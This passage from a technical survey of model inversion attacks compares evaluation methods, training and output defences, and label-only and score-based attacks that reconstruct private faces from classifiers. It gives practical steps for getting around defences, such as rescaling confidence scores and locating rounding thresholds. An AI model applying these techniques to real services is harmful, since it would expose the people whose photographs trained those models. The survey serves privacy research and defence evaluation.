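The attacker does not need all of the extra knowledge. Using a different architecture for the local model reduced performance by less than 2%. In a test on Instagram check-ins, the share of classes identified correctly fell only from 97% to 89% when the target's data came from New York and the attacker's from Los Angeles.

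Salem and colleagues call their setting simplified because each update used only new data and at most 100 samples. The attack would be much harder if a provider retrained its model on thousands of old and new photographs together. The attacker must also have queried the model before the update, since the scores afterwards do not alone show what changed.

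## How leakage is measured and what protective training changes

A separate classifier may identify a reconstructed face as person 17 even if the target model did not leak that person's appearance. The image may contain patterns that classifiers respond to but people don't notice, or it may be a plausible face from the generator that shares only a few features with person 17.

The generator alone can't produce high attack accuracy, because it has no information about who person 17 is. A random generated face would match a chosen person about once in 1,000 tries. But the generator makes the faces look realistic, so a viewer can't tell whether the target model's scores determined the whole face or only the jawline and hair colour.

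Attack accuracy also doesn't show whether an attack recovered any particular photograph. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) criticises it for this reason. In one test, the paper's own attack reached 96.67% attack accuracy but only 0.39 on coverage, which measures how much of the variety in the private photographs the reconstructions capture.

### Pictures that fool both classifiers

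An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier misclassify it. Usually, someone changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, but the classifier gives it a different label. In a Type I adversarial example, the changed picture looks quite different to people, but the classifier's label stays the same.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, point out that a failed reconstruction can fit the second definition exactly. Write *T* for the target model's label, *h* for the judgement of an ideal human observer, *x* for a real photograph and *x′* for the reconstruction. Then

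$$T(x') = T(x) \quad \text{but} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

Model inversion searches for inputs that get a high score, which is also a standard way to make adversarial examples. A second classifier often misclassifies these examples too, especially if it was trained for the same task on similar data, as the evaluation classifier was.

Li and colleagues' evaluation classifier accepted distorted images from RLB-MI. They attribute this to the attack's many queries, which give the search time to find patterns that work on both the target model and the classifier. The problem was most obvious with the target models that had the fewest classes. SMILE largely avoids it by keeping the generator's style values near their usual range.

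Ho and colleagues gave evaluation classifiers reconstructions that their own judge, described below, had rejected as likenesses of the intended person. For one attack, two classifiers accepted 89% and 74% of these pictures as that person. The same two classifiers accepted fewer than 1% of real photographs of strangers labeled with randomly chosen names.

The study concludes that many failed reconstructions contain adversarial features. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a picture that scores highly on the target model may slightly resemble the person, while a picture of a random stranger has no such advantage. The test shows that the evaluation classifier accepts failed reconstructions too easily, but it is weaker evidence of the cause.

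### Asking a different judge

Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts pictures as well as text, to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs of the intended person. On real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini labeled 94% of matching sets and 4% of non-matching sets as the same person.

They rescored 27 set-ups, all of them white-box attacks, and separately tested BREP-MI, a label-only attack that moves generated faces away from the edge of the target's class. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of pictures rejected by Gemini that the evaluation classifier accepted:

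| Attack | Private photographs | Attack accuracy, evaluation classifier | Attack accuracy, Gemini | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FFHQ generator | FaceScrub | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| IF-GMI, generator trained on paintings | FaceScrub | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI, FFHQ generator | CelebA | 88.67% | 48.47% | 88.49% |
| KED-MI, FFHQ generator | CelebA | 42.47% | 38.07% | 41.33% |
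| BREP-MI (label-only) | CelebA | 80.94% | 72.91% | 79.01% |

Across the undefended set-ups, false-positive rates ranged from 41% to 99%, and no attack reached 80% when measured with Gemini. These false positives also distort comparisons between attacks. When PLG-MI and KED-MI attacked the same network, PLG-MI scored more than twice as high as KED-MI with the evaluation classifier, but only about 10 percentage points higher with Gemini.

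Nobody can correct the published figures without rescoring the pictures. Suppose a share *s* of reconstructions are genuine likenesses, and the evaluation classifier accepts a share *t* of the genuine ones and *f* of the others. The attack accuracy is then

$$A = s\,t + (1-s)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{A - f}{t - f}$$

For PPA in the first row, *t* is 0.946 and *f* is 0.901. Because these are so close, a change of one percentage point in *A* changes the estimate of *s* by 22 points.

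Gemini also makes mistakes. It accepted an even smaller share of pictures from the generator trained on paintings than of pictures of real strangers, which may be partly due to the painted style. Rewording the question changed one result by about three points.

To check Gemini against people, Ho and colleagues showed 300 reconstructions to four people each and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Judged against those verdicts, the evaluation classifier had a false-positive rate of 43.70% and Gemini had one of 15.13%, although another table gives 22.88% for Gemini. The classifier's 43.70% is much lower than the rates implied by Gemini's verdicts for most of the stronger attacks. The classifier does therefore produce false positives, but how common they are is less certain than the headline figure of 99% suggests.

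None of the 27 set-ups used confidence-only access. The closest comparison is BREP-MI, which also works without gradients. The evaluation classifier counted most of BREP-MI's failed pictures as successes, but it overstated the attack's success by only eight points because most of the pictures were good. The size of the error for an attack such as RLB-MI is unknown.

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) tested attacks on models that process both pictures and text. Human judges accepted 53% to 61% of the reconstructions as showing the right identity.

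In the DiffMI study, Wang and colleagues tried to make automatic scoring harder to fool. They checked whether a reconstruction matched other photographs of the same person and averaged the results over four recognition models. One of the four was the target itself, so reconstructions that fool only the target can still raise the average by up to 25 percentage points.

*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* trains its evaluation classifier on different data from the target model's, which should make the two models less likely to share quirks. It assesses broad classes such as types of vehicle. Using separate data to evaluate a face classifier would require other photographs of the same people.

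### How protective training works

A provider can also train the target model in a way that is meant to reveal less. The main methods are:

- **MID** penalises the model during training when its outputs carry a lot of information about its inputs.
- **BiDO** penalises dependence between the input and the network's internal values, while rewarding dependence between those values and the correct label.
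- **Transfer learning** starts with a network trained on public data, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. Fewer layers can then store private details.
- **Negative label smoothing** changes the scores that the model tries to produce.

Ordinary training aims for a score of 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. With *K* classes and a smoothing factor α, label smoothing aims instead for

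$$q_{\text{right}} = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad q_{\text{other}} = \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

A positive α makes the model less certain, while a negative α makes it more certain. With 1,000 people and α = −0.05, the target scores are about 1.05 for the right person and −0.00005 for each of the others. Softmax can't produce these scores, so training keeps pushing the model towards extreme certainty.

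Errors in measuring attack accuracy can distort how effective these methods appear. When Ho and colleagues rescored PPA's attack on a ResNet-101 network, transfer learning cut attack accuracy from 84.69% to 34.17% as measured by the evaluation classifier, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% as measured by Gemini. Ho and colleagues think the frozen layers made the target less similar to the evaluation classifier, so pictures that fooled the target no longer fooled the evaluation classifier. If so, transfer learning mostly removed false successes. Attack accuracy was lower with negative label smoothing, at 16.56% by the evaluation classifier and 10.54% by Gemini.

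### Defended models under confidence-only attack

Li and colleagues tested the four methods against white-box and confidence-only attacks. The table gives attack accuracy against a MobileNetV2 network trained on VGGFace2, for 49 people. PPA has white-box access. RLB-MI and SMILE use confidence scores and a public face generator, and SMILE also needs a pre-trained recognition network.

| Defence | PPA, CelebA generator | RLB-MI, CelebA generator | SMILE, CelebA generator | RLB-MI, FFHQ generator | SMILE, FFHQ generator |
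|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MID | 93.9% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 40.8% | 28.6% |
| BiDO | 93.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Negative label smoothing | 87.8% | 4.1% | 30.6% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Transfer learning | 81.6% | 14.3% | 20.4% | 28.6% | 30.6% |

With MID and the CelebA generator, PPA succeeded for 46 people and RLB-MI for three. Li and colleagues conclude that these defences hinder confidence-only attacks much more than white-box ones. The evidence is incomplete because they report no attacks on undefended MobileNetV2 networks. However, RLB-MI reached 43% on their undefended ResNet50 network with the same generator, so the defences probably caused a large drop.

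The defences made the private information harder to find but didn't remove it. PPA could still extract it from the weights, and RLB-MI's result against MID rose from three people to 20 when the attacker switched to the downloadable FFHQ generator.

MID may be difficult to attack largely because the defended model adds random noise when it answers. Li and colleagues think this noise prevents a gradient-free search from settling on a good face. A search that compares scores of 0.02 and 0.03 can't improve reliably if the same picture might get either one. They therefore skipped SMILE's final search against MID and reported only the results from its surrogate.

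If the service drew fresh noise for every query, an attacker could reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the replies. Averaging 100 replies would cut independent noise to a tenth, but it would take 100 times as many queries. An attacker without the weights might find that too expensive, so a defence can be useful in practice even if it would fail against an attacker with white-box access.

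### Adapting the attack to the defence

Low attack accuracy may mean that the model is private or that the attack was badly chosen. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) investigated this in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* by changing two ordinary settings of PPA. They replaced the objective that the search optimizes and made the initial learning rate, which controls the size of the search's steps, ten times larger. The target models and the generator stayed the same, and all the attacks had white-box access.

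They also rescored the standard attack's pictures with a second evaluation classifier. It had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that the trainer has deliberately altered to mislead it. Such a network relies more on features that people can see. The results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub were:

| Target model | Standard attack | Best attack tried | Standard attack, second evaluator |
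|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.823 | 0.969 | 0.463 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.069 |
| Transfer learning | 0.151 | 0.459 | 0.131 |
| MID | 0.391 | 0.590 | 0.219 |
| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.876 | 0.494 |
| Mixup | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.331 |
| Adversarial training (stronger version) | 0.430 | 0.632 | 0.901 |

Negative label smoothing had looked like one of the best defences, but a simple change of attack raised the measured leakage more than sixfold. The improved attack borrowed the defence's own formula. The slope of its objective with respect to the chosen person's logit is

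$$p_{\text{right}} - q_{\text{right}}$$

With ordinary training targets, this slope shrinks to zero as the person's score approaches 1, so the search no longer has a direction to follow. When α = −0.05, the slope is still about −0.05 at a score of 1, and the search can keep refining the face.

The rise in attack accuracy from 0.105 to 0.692 probably reflects more accurate reconstructions of faces, not just better adversarial patterns. Smith and colleagues also used FaceNet, a separate recognition network, to measure how far the reconstructions were from the private photographs. For negative label smoothing, the change of attack reduced the average distance from 1.217 to 0.796, slightly below the 0.806 for the undefended model under the standard attack. But the same change had little effect on CelebA, where attack accuracy against this defence rose only from 0.340 to 0.359.

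Changing the evaluator raised the score for the adversarially trained target from 0.430 to 0.901 and lowered the score for the undefended target from 0.823 to 0.463, even though the pictures were identical. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator's scores as definitive. An evaluator seems to give higher scores to reconstructions from targets that rely on the same kind of features as it does, so a ranking based on one evaluator may partly reflect how similar each target is to that evaluator.

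Ho and colleagues argue that standard tests overstate leakage, while Smith and colleagues argue that they understate it. Both can be right, because a lenient evaluator can accept pictures that show little of the person, and a weak attack can miss information that a better one would find.

### What carries over to confidence-only access

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can use part of Smith and colleagues' method. The new objective depends only on those scores, so the attacker can calculate it from the full confidence vector, provided the service doesn't round the smallest scores to zero. The attacker can also take larger steps, which are possible in any search. Another option could be to train a surrogate model and run the improved attack on it.

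An attacker who sees only confidence scores lacks the exact gradients that made the white-box search efficient, and needs more queries to try each new setting. Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries per person for RLB-MI, so trying three versions at $0.001 per query would cost $240 per person. A real attacker would also have no evaluation classifier for judging which version worked best.

The white-box results therefore show that a defended model can still contain private information, but not that a customer can extract it. They are also a reason to distrust low scores from a single fixed attack, including those in Li and colleagues' tests. An attacker who tuned RLB-MI for each defence might score higher.

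### Protection through false certainty

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains how some defences mislead the search. Target models gave unusually high confidence scores to strangers' faces when trained with BiDO, negative label smoothing or MIDRE, which erases random parts of the training pictures. On FaceScrub, the average top score for a stranger was 0.42 without a defence, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing.

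An attack usually starts from a generated face that resembles nobody in the private data. In an undefended model, the score for person 17 stays low until the face becomes similar to person 17, so a rising score is a useful guide for the search. These defended models also give high scores for person 17 to many faces that look nothing like that person. The search soon reaches a score near 1, where the gradient fades, and stops at the wrong face.

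To test this explanation, the researchers divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme without changing the predicted label. When they raised a defended model's temperature from 4 to 35, the average top score for strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Making an undefended model's scores more extreme reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

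These attacks were white-box too, but a confidence-only attacker could soften the scores in the same way. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ is equivalent to raising each score to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j(x)^{1/\tau}}$$

An attacker who rescales scores of 0.99990, 0.00009 and 0.00001 at a temperature of 10 gets about 0.58, 0.23 and 0.18. This requires no extra queries, but the service must return the small scores without rounding them. False certainty alone should therefore offer little protection when a service returns precise scores. Zhang, Lan and colleagues did not test such an attack.

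Protective training can make a classifier less reliable for its ordinary users. A company that uses a face classifier to control a door, for example, might reject anyone whose top score is below a threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of photographs of people the model was trained to recognize, the undefended model accepted 19% of strangers, while the model trained with negative label smoothing accepted 98%. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because the usual tests include only people in the training data.

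### Mixup and the link with robustness

Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommend Mixup, a less demanding alternative that trains the classifier on blended pairs of pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. A picture made of 70% person 17 and 30% person 400 should get scores of 0.7 and 0.3 for those two people. On FaceScrub, Mixup reduced PPA's attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell by less than two points. The average top score for strangers also fell, from 0.42 to 0.27.

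They used only standard attacks, however. Smith and colleagues had reported a month earlier that adapting the attack raised a Mixup model's leakage from 0.488 to 0.906. The two Mixup models were probably not equally well protected, since the standard attack did much better against Smith and colleagues' version. The stronger protection might survive an adapted attack, but that would need to be tested.

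Across defences, Smith and colleagues found that models that better resist small, deliberate changes to a picture tend to leak more recognisable faces. These robust models base their decisions on visible features, such as the shape of the eyes, which an attacker wants to recover. A model that relies on faint patterns gives the attacker less to reconstruct but is easier to fool.

Smith and colleagues fitted this relationship to undefended models and three older defences, then used it to predict leakage under the other defences. Using the adapted attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator improved the fit from 0.598 to 0.740, where 1 is perfect. They ask whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without an equal loss of robustness.

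Mixup looks like a candidate in Zhang, Lan and colleagues' results. The FaceScrub model's accuracy fell only from 0.847 to 0.756 when its inputs were deliberately changed by very small amounts. But that comparison also relies on the untested assumption that the low accuracy of attacks on the model reflects privacy.

### Models with lower numerical precision

Quantisation stores a model's weights and internal values with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and lets it run with less computing power. It can also change what an attacker recovers. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tested this on classifiers of faces, palmprints and irises.

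Rounding turns a smooth function into a series of steps, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. In one study, a white-box attack on 8-bit palmprint models therefore had no usable gradient. That failure would be poor evidence of privacy, because the models' answers might still reveal as much as before. The study therefore concentrated on attacks that use only labels or confidence scores.

A 4-bit palmprint model reduced the success rate of a reinforcement learning attack that used only confidence scores from 54% to 26%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.01% to 96.55%. A reconstruction counted as a success only if both the target model and an independent evaluator identified it as the intended person, so the successes may include images that merely fooled both.

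Liu and Zhu achieved this reduction by quantising each layer to a separately chosen precision and penalising changes that would move the classes further apart, since well-separated classes may help an attacker. A provider can apply their method to a finished model without retraining its original weights. The result is encouraging because it was measured against a confidence-only attack, but an attacker who adapted to the quantised model might reverse some of the reduction.

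### Why protecting single records may not protect a class

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about training data instead of relying on the failure of known attacks. Let *M* be a randomised training method, and let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

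The parameter ε limits how much adding or removing one record can affect the outcome, with a smaller ε setting a tighter limit, and δ allows a small chance of exceeding it. Training methods usually enforce this limit by restricting each record's influence and adding noise to the weight updates.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested GAMIN, an attack that needs only scores, shapes and the range of input values, on a digit classifier trained with differential privacy. With ε = 2.9 and δ = 0.00001, the classifier was 89% accurate. The attack's surrogate copied it about as well as it copied the unprotected version (fidelity was 0.74, compared with 0.73), but the convergence score worsened from 0.08 to 0.16. The researchers also asked people to identify the reconstructed digits, and concluded that differential privacy did not prevent the attack.

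Differential privacy protects single records, but class reconstruction recovers what many records have in common. MNIST, for example, has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so removing one changes the average brightness of any pixel by at most about 1/6,000 of the full range. A training method can therefore hide whether any particular image was present and still reveal the average digit almost perfectly.

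Aïvodji and colleagues note that protecting a class would require group privacy, which hides the presence of all its records together. The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. Ignoring δ, the factor for a group of *k* records is

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

For a single record, ε = 2.9 gives a factor of about 18. If the face classifier was trained on 30 photographs of person 17, the factor for all 30 is e^87, or about 6 × 10^37, which provides no protection.

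Unlike an average digit, which is harmless, the average of 30 photographs of one person may be a recognisable portrait. The provider could apply the differential privacy guarantee to each person's whole set of photographs rather than to single pictures. With a small ε, however, the model would have to behave almost the same whether or not it was trained on a given person's photographs, so it could not reliably recognise that person.

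## Returning less information and limiting queries

A provider can leave the trained model unchanged and have the service round the scores, return fewer of them or none, alter them in other ways, or charge for queries and limit their number. These measures don't remove private information from the model, so they help only while the attacker has to go through the service.

### Rounding the scores

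In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding on the simplest of their face classifiers, a softmax regression trained on images of 40 people. They rounded each score to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, then ran the attack that estimates gradients from scores. The attack produced no recognisable face when scores were rounded to 0.05, and no image at all when they were rounded to 0.1. They concluded that a service could return scores precise enough for many purposes and still resist reconstruction.

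The attack probably produces an empty result because it starts from a black picture and measures each slope by making a tiny change to the picture. If rounding hides the effect of every such change, all the measured slopes are zero and the picture stays black.

An attack that takes larger steps loses much less. Take the earlier logistic regression with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, and round its scores to the nearest 0.1. At the input (0, 0), moving the first number by 0.01 in either direction gives scores of 0.627 and 0.618. The service reports both as 0.6, so the measured slope is zero instead of 0.47. But the attack that solves for the weights uses inputs a whole unit apart:

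| Input | Exact score | Rounded score | Log-odds of the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The same subtractions as before now give weights of about 1.8 and −0.8 and a constant of 0.4, so three queries are enough to copy the model fairly accurately.

More queries would remove most of the remaining error. The reported score switches from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true score is 0.65, and from 0.7 to 0.8 where it is 0.75. An attacker who raises the first input from zero finds these switches at 0.0595 and 0.2993. The log-odds of 0.65 and 0.75 are 0.619 and 1.099, and dividing their difference by the distance between the switches gives a weight of 2.00. Binary search finds each switch in about ten queries. Labels don't allow this calculation because they switch only once, at 0.5.

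Rounding hides more when a classifier has many classes. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns every score below 0.05 into zero, so at most 20 of the 1,000 scores in the running example can stay above zero. A search for person 17 has nothing to guide it until it finds a face that scores at least 0.05 for that person. Attacks that jump between quite different faces, such as RLB-MI, might still find one, but RLB-MI would lose the early signal that its logarithmic reward depends on.

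Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined whether an attacker could adapt to rounding. Their result covers one attack on one model without hidden layers. Rounding is also limited because the reply still shows the winning class, and an attacker can ignore the scores and use only that.

### Returning only the top classes

A service that returns only the top five scores hides person 17's score until a picture looks enough like that person to put them in the top five. If generated faces matched all 1,000 people equally often, an attacker would need about 200 faces on average before person 17 entered the top five, and about 1,000 before person 17 came first. Real matches are spread much less evenly, so some people would take far longer to appear.

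Once person 17 is in the list, the service returns that person's exact score as long as the search stays nearby, so the search can continue much as it would with the full list. Truncation therefore mainly delays the start of class reconstruction. It doesn't prevent input reconstruction either, since inversion networks trained on truncated vectors could still reconstruct inputs.

### Finding a direction from labels

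Returning only the label doesn't prevent model inversion, though it removes the small rises in score that some searches depend on. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents BREP-MI, an attack that needs only labels. The attacker knows the model's task and has a face generator trained on public photographs. The attack assumes that a person's most typical faces lie far from the boundary at which the label changes to someone else.

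The attacker first generates random faces until the target model labels one as person 17. Around that face's latent vector *z*, the attacker picks *N* random directions $u_1, \dots, u_N$, takes a step of length *R* in each, and requests a label for every resulting face. The estimated direction is

$$\hat{M}(z, R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n$$

where Φ is 0 if the label is still person 17 and −1 if it has changed. Only the steps that leave the class count, and each one pushes the search the opposite way.

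Suppose the latent vector has two numbers and the attacker tries steps north, south, east and west. If only the eastern face gets a different label, the formula gives (−0.25, 0), so the attacker moves west. If the new face isn't labelled as person 17, the attacker undoes the move and tries other directions. When all the steps stay within the class, the attacker increases *R* by 30% and starts again. Kahla and colleagues used 32 directions per round and an initial *R* of 2, and gave up after 1,000 rounds at the same radius.

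For a linear classifier, they proved that the average estimated direction approaches the true gradient as *R* grows. In a deep network, the boundary curves, and beyond some radius a larger *R* makes the estimate worse. They recorded how often the faces were right at each radius, for 300 people from CelebA:

| Radius reached | Share of people who got that far | Attack accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|
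| 2.00 | 100% | 23% |
| 4.39 | 100% | 56% |
| 7.43 | 100% | 72% |
| 12.55 | 71% | 80% |
| 21.21 | 2% | 60% |

The rise from 23% to 72% is good evidence that the method works, because the attacks on all 300 people reached those radii. The later rows compare different groups of people, and the last row covers only five. An attacker can't tell which radius is best, but the stopping rule gave 75.67% overall, close to the best any single radius could have achieved.

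The attack's weak point is its first step, finding a random face that the model gives the right label. Han and colleagues object that nobody can predict how many faces an attacker will have to try, and that for some people no random face may ever get the right label.

### Copying a model from its labels

LOKT, the attack that trains a generator and a surrogate on labels, can learn even when the generator produces the wrong person's face. Early in training, the generator may produce a face for person 17 that the target labels as person 400, and LOKT then uses that face as an example of person 400. The attack uses the public photographs only to teach the generator what real faces look like.

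Nguyen and colleagues compared LOKT's surrogate with one trained on public photographs labelled by the target. The same white-box attack, run on each surrogate, had an accuracy of 5.87% with the simpler one, 9.60% after they balanced the classes, and 42.07% with LOKT's. A stronger white-box attack, PLG-MI, raised LOKT's accuracy to 81%, and combining three surrogates raised it to 93.93%. BREP-MI reached 73.93% on the same target.

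LOKT also outperformed BREP-MI in harder conditions. With a generator trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA, LOKT reached 62% and BREP-MI 43%. Against models protected by the training defences BiDO and MID, LOKT reached about 60% and BREP-MI less than 40%. A provider that combined protective training with label-only replies would still have been exposed in these tests.

The 94% probably overestimates how many faces a person would recognise, since the measured success of some attacks, including PLG-MI, fell by nearly half when Gemini judged the pictures. LOKT's lead over BREP-MI looks more reliable, because Mechanical Turk participants who saw real photographs of the target preferred LOKT's reconstruction in 64.3% of comparisons.

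A third approach tries to rebuild the missing score. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, add random noise to pictures of the target person and count how often the label changes. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share μ of the noisy pictures get the wrong label, the typical distance to the boundary is about

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ here is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. The attacker fits a simple linear model to convert that distance into a score, say 0.78, and divides the remaining 0.22 evenly among the other classes. The attack then trains an inversion network on such reconstructed vectors.

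This attack requires pictures of the person whose face the attacker wants to recover. Ye and colleagues suggest that the attacker might have only profile views from the Internet and want a better portrait. But an attacker who already has those pictures learns much less that is new from the model.

### What hiding the scores buys

Han and colleagues ran two attacks that read scores and one that reads labels with the same generator. The targets were all Face.evoLVe networks:

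| Private photographs | Generator's photographs | MIRROR (scores) | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Same collection | 0.530 | 0.793 | 0.721 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.266 | 0.433 | 0.410 |
| FaceScrub | Same collection | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 0.250 | 0.385 | 0.260 |
| PubFig83 | Same collection | 0.280 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 0.260 | 0.400 | 0.360 |

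The label-only attack, BREP-MI, was between 2 and 15 percentage points less successful than the best attack that used scores. MIRROR never beat BREP-MI despite having access to scores, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the scores did. A provider that tested MIRROR as its only score-based attack would have seen no benefit from hiding scores.

Returning only labels helps mainly by increasing the number of queries an attack needs and reducing the number of people it can reconstruct. LOKT needs more than 12 million queries before it reconstructs anyone. On a service with thousands of classes, an attacker who sees only labels may never get a first match for most of the people, as Li and colleagues found with their 8,631-person model.

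But some people can still be attacked cheaply. Li and colleagues targeted the people with the most matches, using only labels and a surrogate. With 20,000 queries and the FFHQ generator, their attack accuracy was 31% to 37% on one target network and 45% to 55% on another. At $0.001 each, those queries would cost $20.

Hiding scores should help most against input reconstruction. When the service returns only a label, it gives the same reply for every stranger whose closest match is person 400, so an attacker who finds an input that gets that reply can recover little more than a typical picture for that class. Hiding scores should help less against attribute inference, since attacks using labels alone did about as well as attacks using scores on the census data.

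This protection also makes the service less useful to honest customers. If the service returns only labels, a company that uses the classifier to control a door can't use a low top score to detect a stranger and turn them away.

### Purifying the scores

A service can also alter the confidence scores before returning them. In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) place a second network, the purifier, between the model and the customer. It compresses each confidence vector and then rebuilds it, which preserves general patterns but removes many of the small differences that distinguish one input from another.

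The purifier *P* trains against an inversion network *A* that tries to recover the input *x* from the purified scores. Write *s* for the original scores and *c* for the winning class. The purifier's training reduces

$$\lVert P(s) - s \rVert + \lambda\,H(c, P(s)) - \alpha\,\lVert A(P(s)) - x \rVert$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, the second keeps the winning class the same, and the third rewards the purifier when the inversion network does badly. The provider discards *A* after training.

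An attacker then tried to reconstruct inputs from the purified scores, with these results:

| Private data | Reconstruction error, original scores | Reconstruction error, purified scores | Classifier accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub faces | 0.0114 | 0.0448 | 77.68%, 77.48% |
| CIFAR10 objects | 1.4357 | 1.4941 | 95.92%, 95.80% |
| Purchase100 shopping records | 0.1426 | 0.1521 | 84.36%, 84.17% |

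The error on faces nearly quadrupled, while the other two errors barely changed. The CIFAR10 model returns only ten scores, so the attacker may have had little information to lose. Most of the increase on faces came from the compression itself, since a purifier trained without the practice attacker already raised the error to 0.0443.

The purifier has little effect on honest users. In these tests, it lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points and changed the scores by less than 5.5%, and replies took 1.64 times as long on average. But the provider needs suitable data to train it. When Yang, Shao and colleagues trained a purifier for the face classifier on CIFAR10 pictures, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 50%.

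Purification doesn't hide labels, because the purifier learns to preserve them. In the study, a membership inference attack that used only labels worked as well with purification as without it. BREP-MI and LOKT also use only labels, so they should be almost unaffected. The study's inversion test covered only input reconstruction, so the effect on a search such as RLB-MI's is unknown.

### Answering by majority vote

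*Robust Privacy* targets attacks that use labels. The service makes many copies of each picture, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture is then less likely to change the returned label.

The method comes with a guarantee for a single reply. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, then no change to the picture smaller than

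$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the label, apart from an allowance for sampling error. An observer who sees the label can't tell the picture from any other within that distance. With σ = 0.05 and shares of 90% and 10%, *R* is about 0.064.

The study ran BREP-MI against a face classifier for 1,000 people and tried to reconstruct 100 of them. With 100 noisy copies per query, it measured:

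| Noise (σ) | BREP-MI's success rate | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 44% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| 0.06 | 17% | 95.0% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |

At σ = 0.1 the attack's success rate fell to 4%. Replacing some labels at random worked much worse, leaving the success rate at 71% even after accuracy had dropped to 95.4%. Training with differential privacy lowered the success rate to 17% only at an accuracy of 61.7%, and with settings so weak that the formal guarantee was meaningless.

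The guarantee probably doesn't explain these results. On a 64-by-64 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.064 allows an average change of about 0.0006 per value, or roughly a seventh of one brightness level. BREP-MI's smallest steps change the latent vector by 2, which should alter the face far more. The protection more likely comes from the voting reshaping the boundaries between people, and the formula doesn't measure how well that would work against a different attack.

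Ordinary customers may also lose more accuracy than the table shows, because the test pictures may have been unusually easy. The unprotected model classified all 1,000 correctly, whereas Han and colleagues' comparable classifiers scored 88% to 91% on CelebA. The provider also has to run the model 100 times per query. Using ten copies instead of 100 at σ = 0.08 lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 78.3% and raised the attack's success rate from 8% to 12%.

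*Robust Privacy* also tests attribute inference, using a health model that flags high-risk patients. An attacker who knew everything about a flagged patient except age could narrow the age to a median range of 23.5 years. The strongest setting widened this range to about 30 years but reduced accuracy from 100% to 84%.

Voting does not stop an attacker from copying the model. In a test on CIFAR10, the accuracy of the copy followed that of the protected model. LOKT starts by making such a copy from labels, so it may get around this defence, though the study didn't test it.

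### What the queries cost

Li and colleagues split the queries of each attack into those that an attacker sends once per service and those for each person. The table adds LOKT, from Nguyen and colleagues' count, and prices everything at $0.001 per query:

| Attack | Sent once | Sent per person | Total for one person | Price for one person | Price for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE (scores) | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | $3.50 | $52.50 |
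| RLB-MI (scores) | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | $80 | $4,000 |
| MIRROR (scores) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | $120 | $1,100 |
| LOKT (labels) | 12.66 million | 0 | 12.66 million | $12,660 | $12,660 |

The query count for RLB-MI may be twice what an attacker needs, since its main settings require only one query per attempt. If RLB-MI takes 80,000 queries per person, LOKT takes fewer queries in total once the attacker wants the faces of more than about 158 people.

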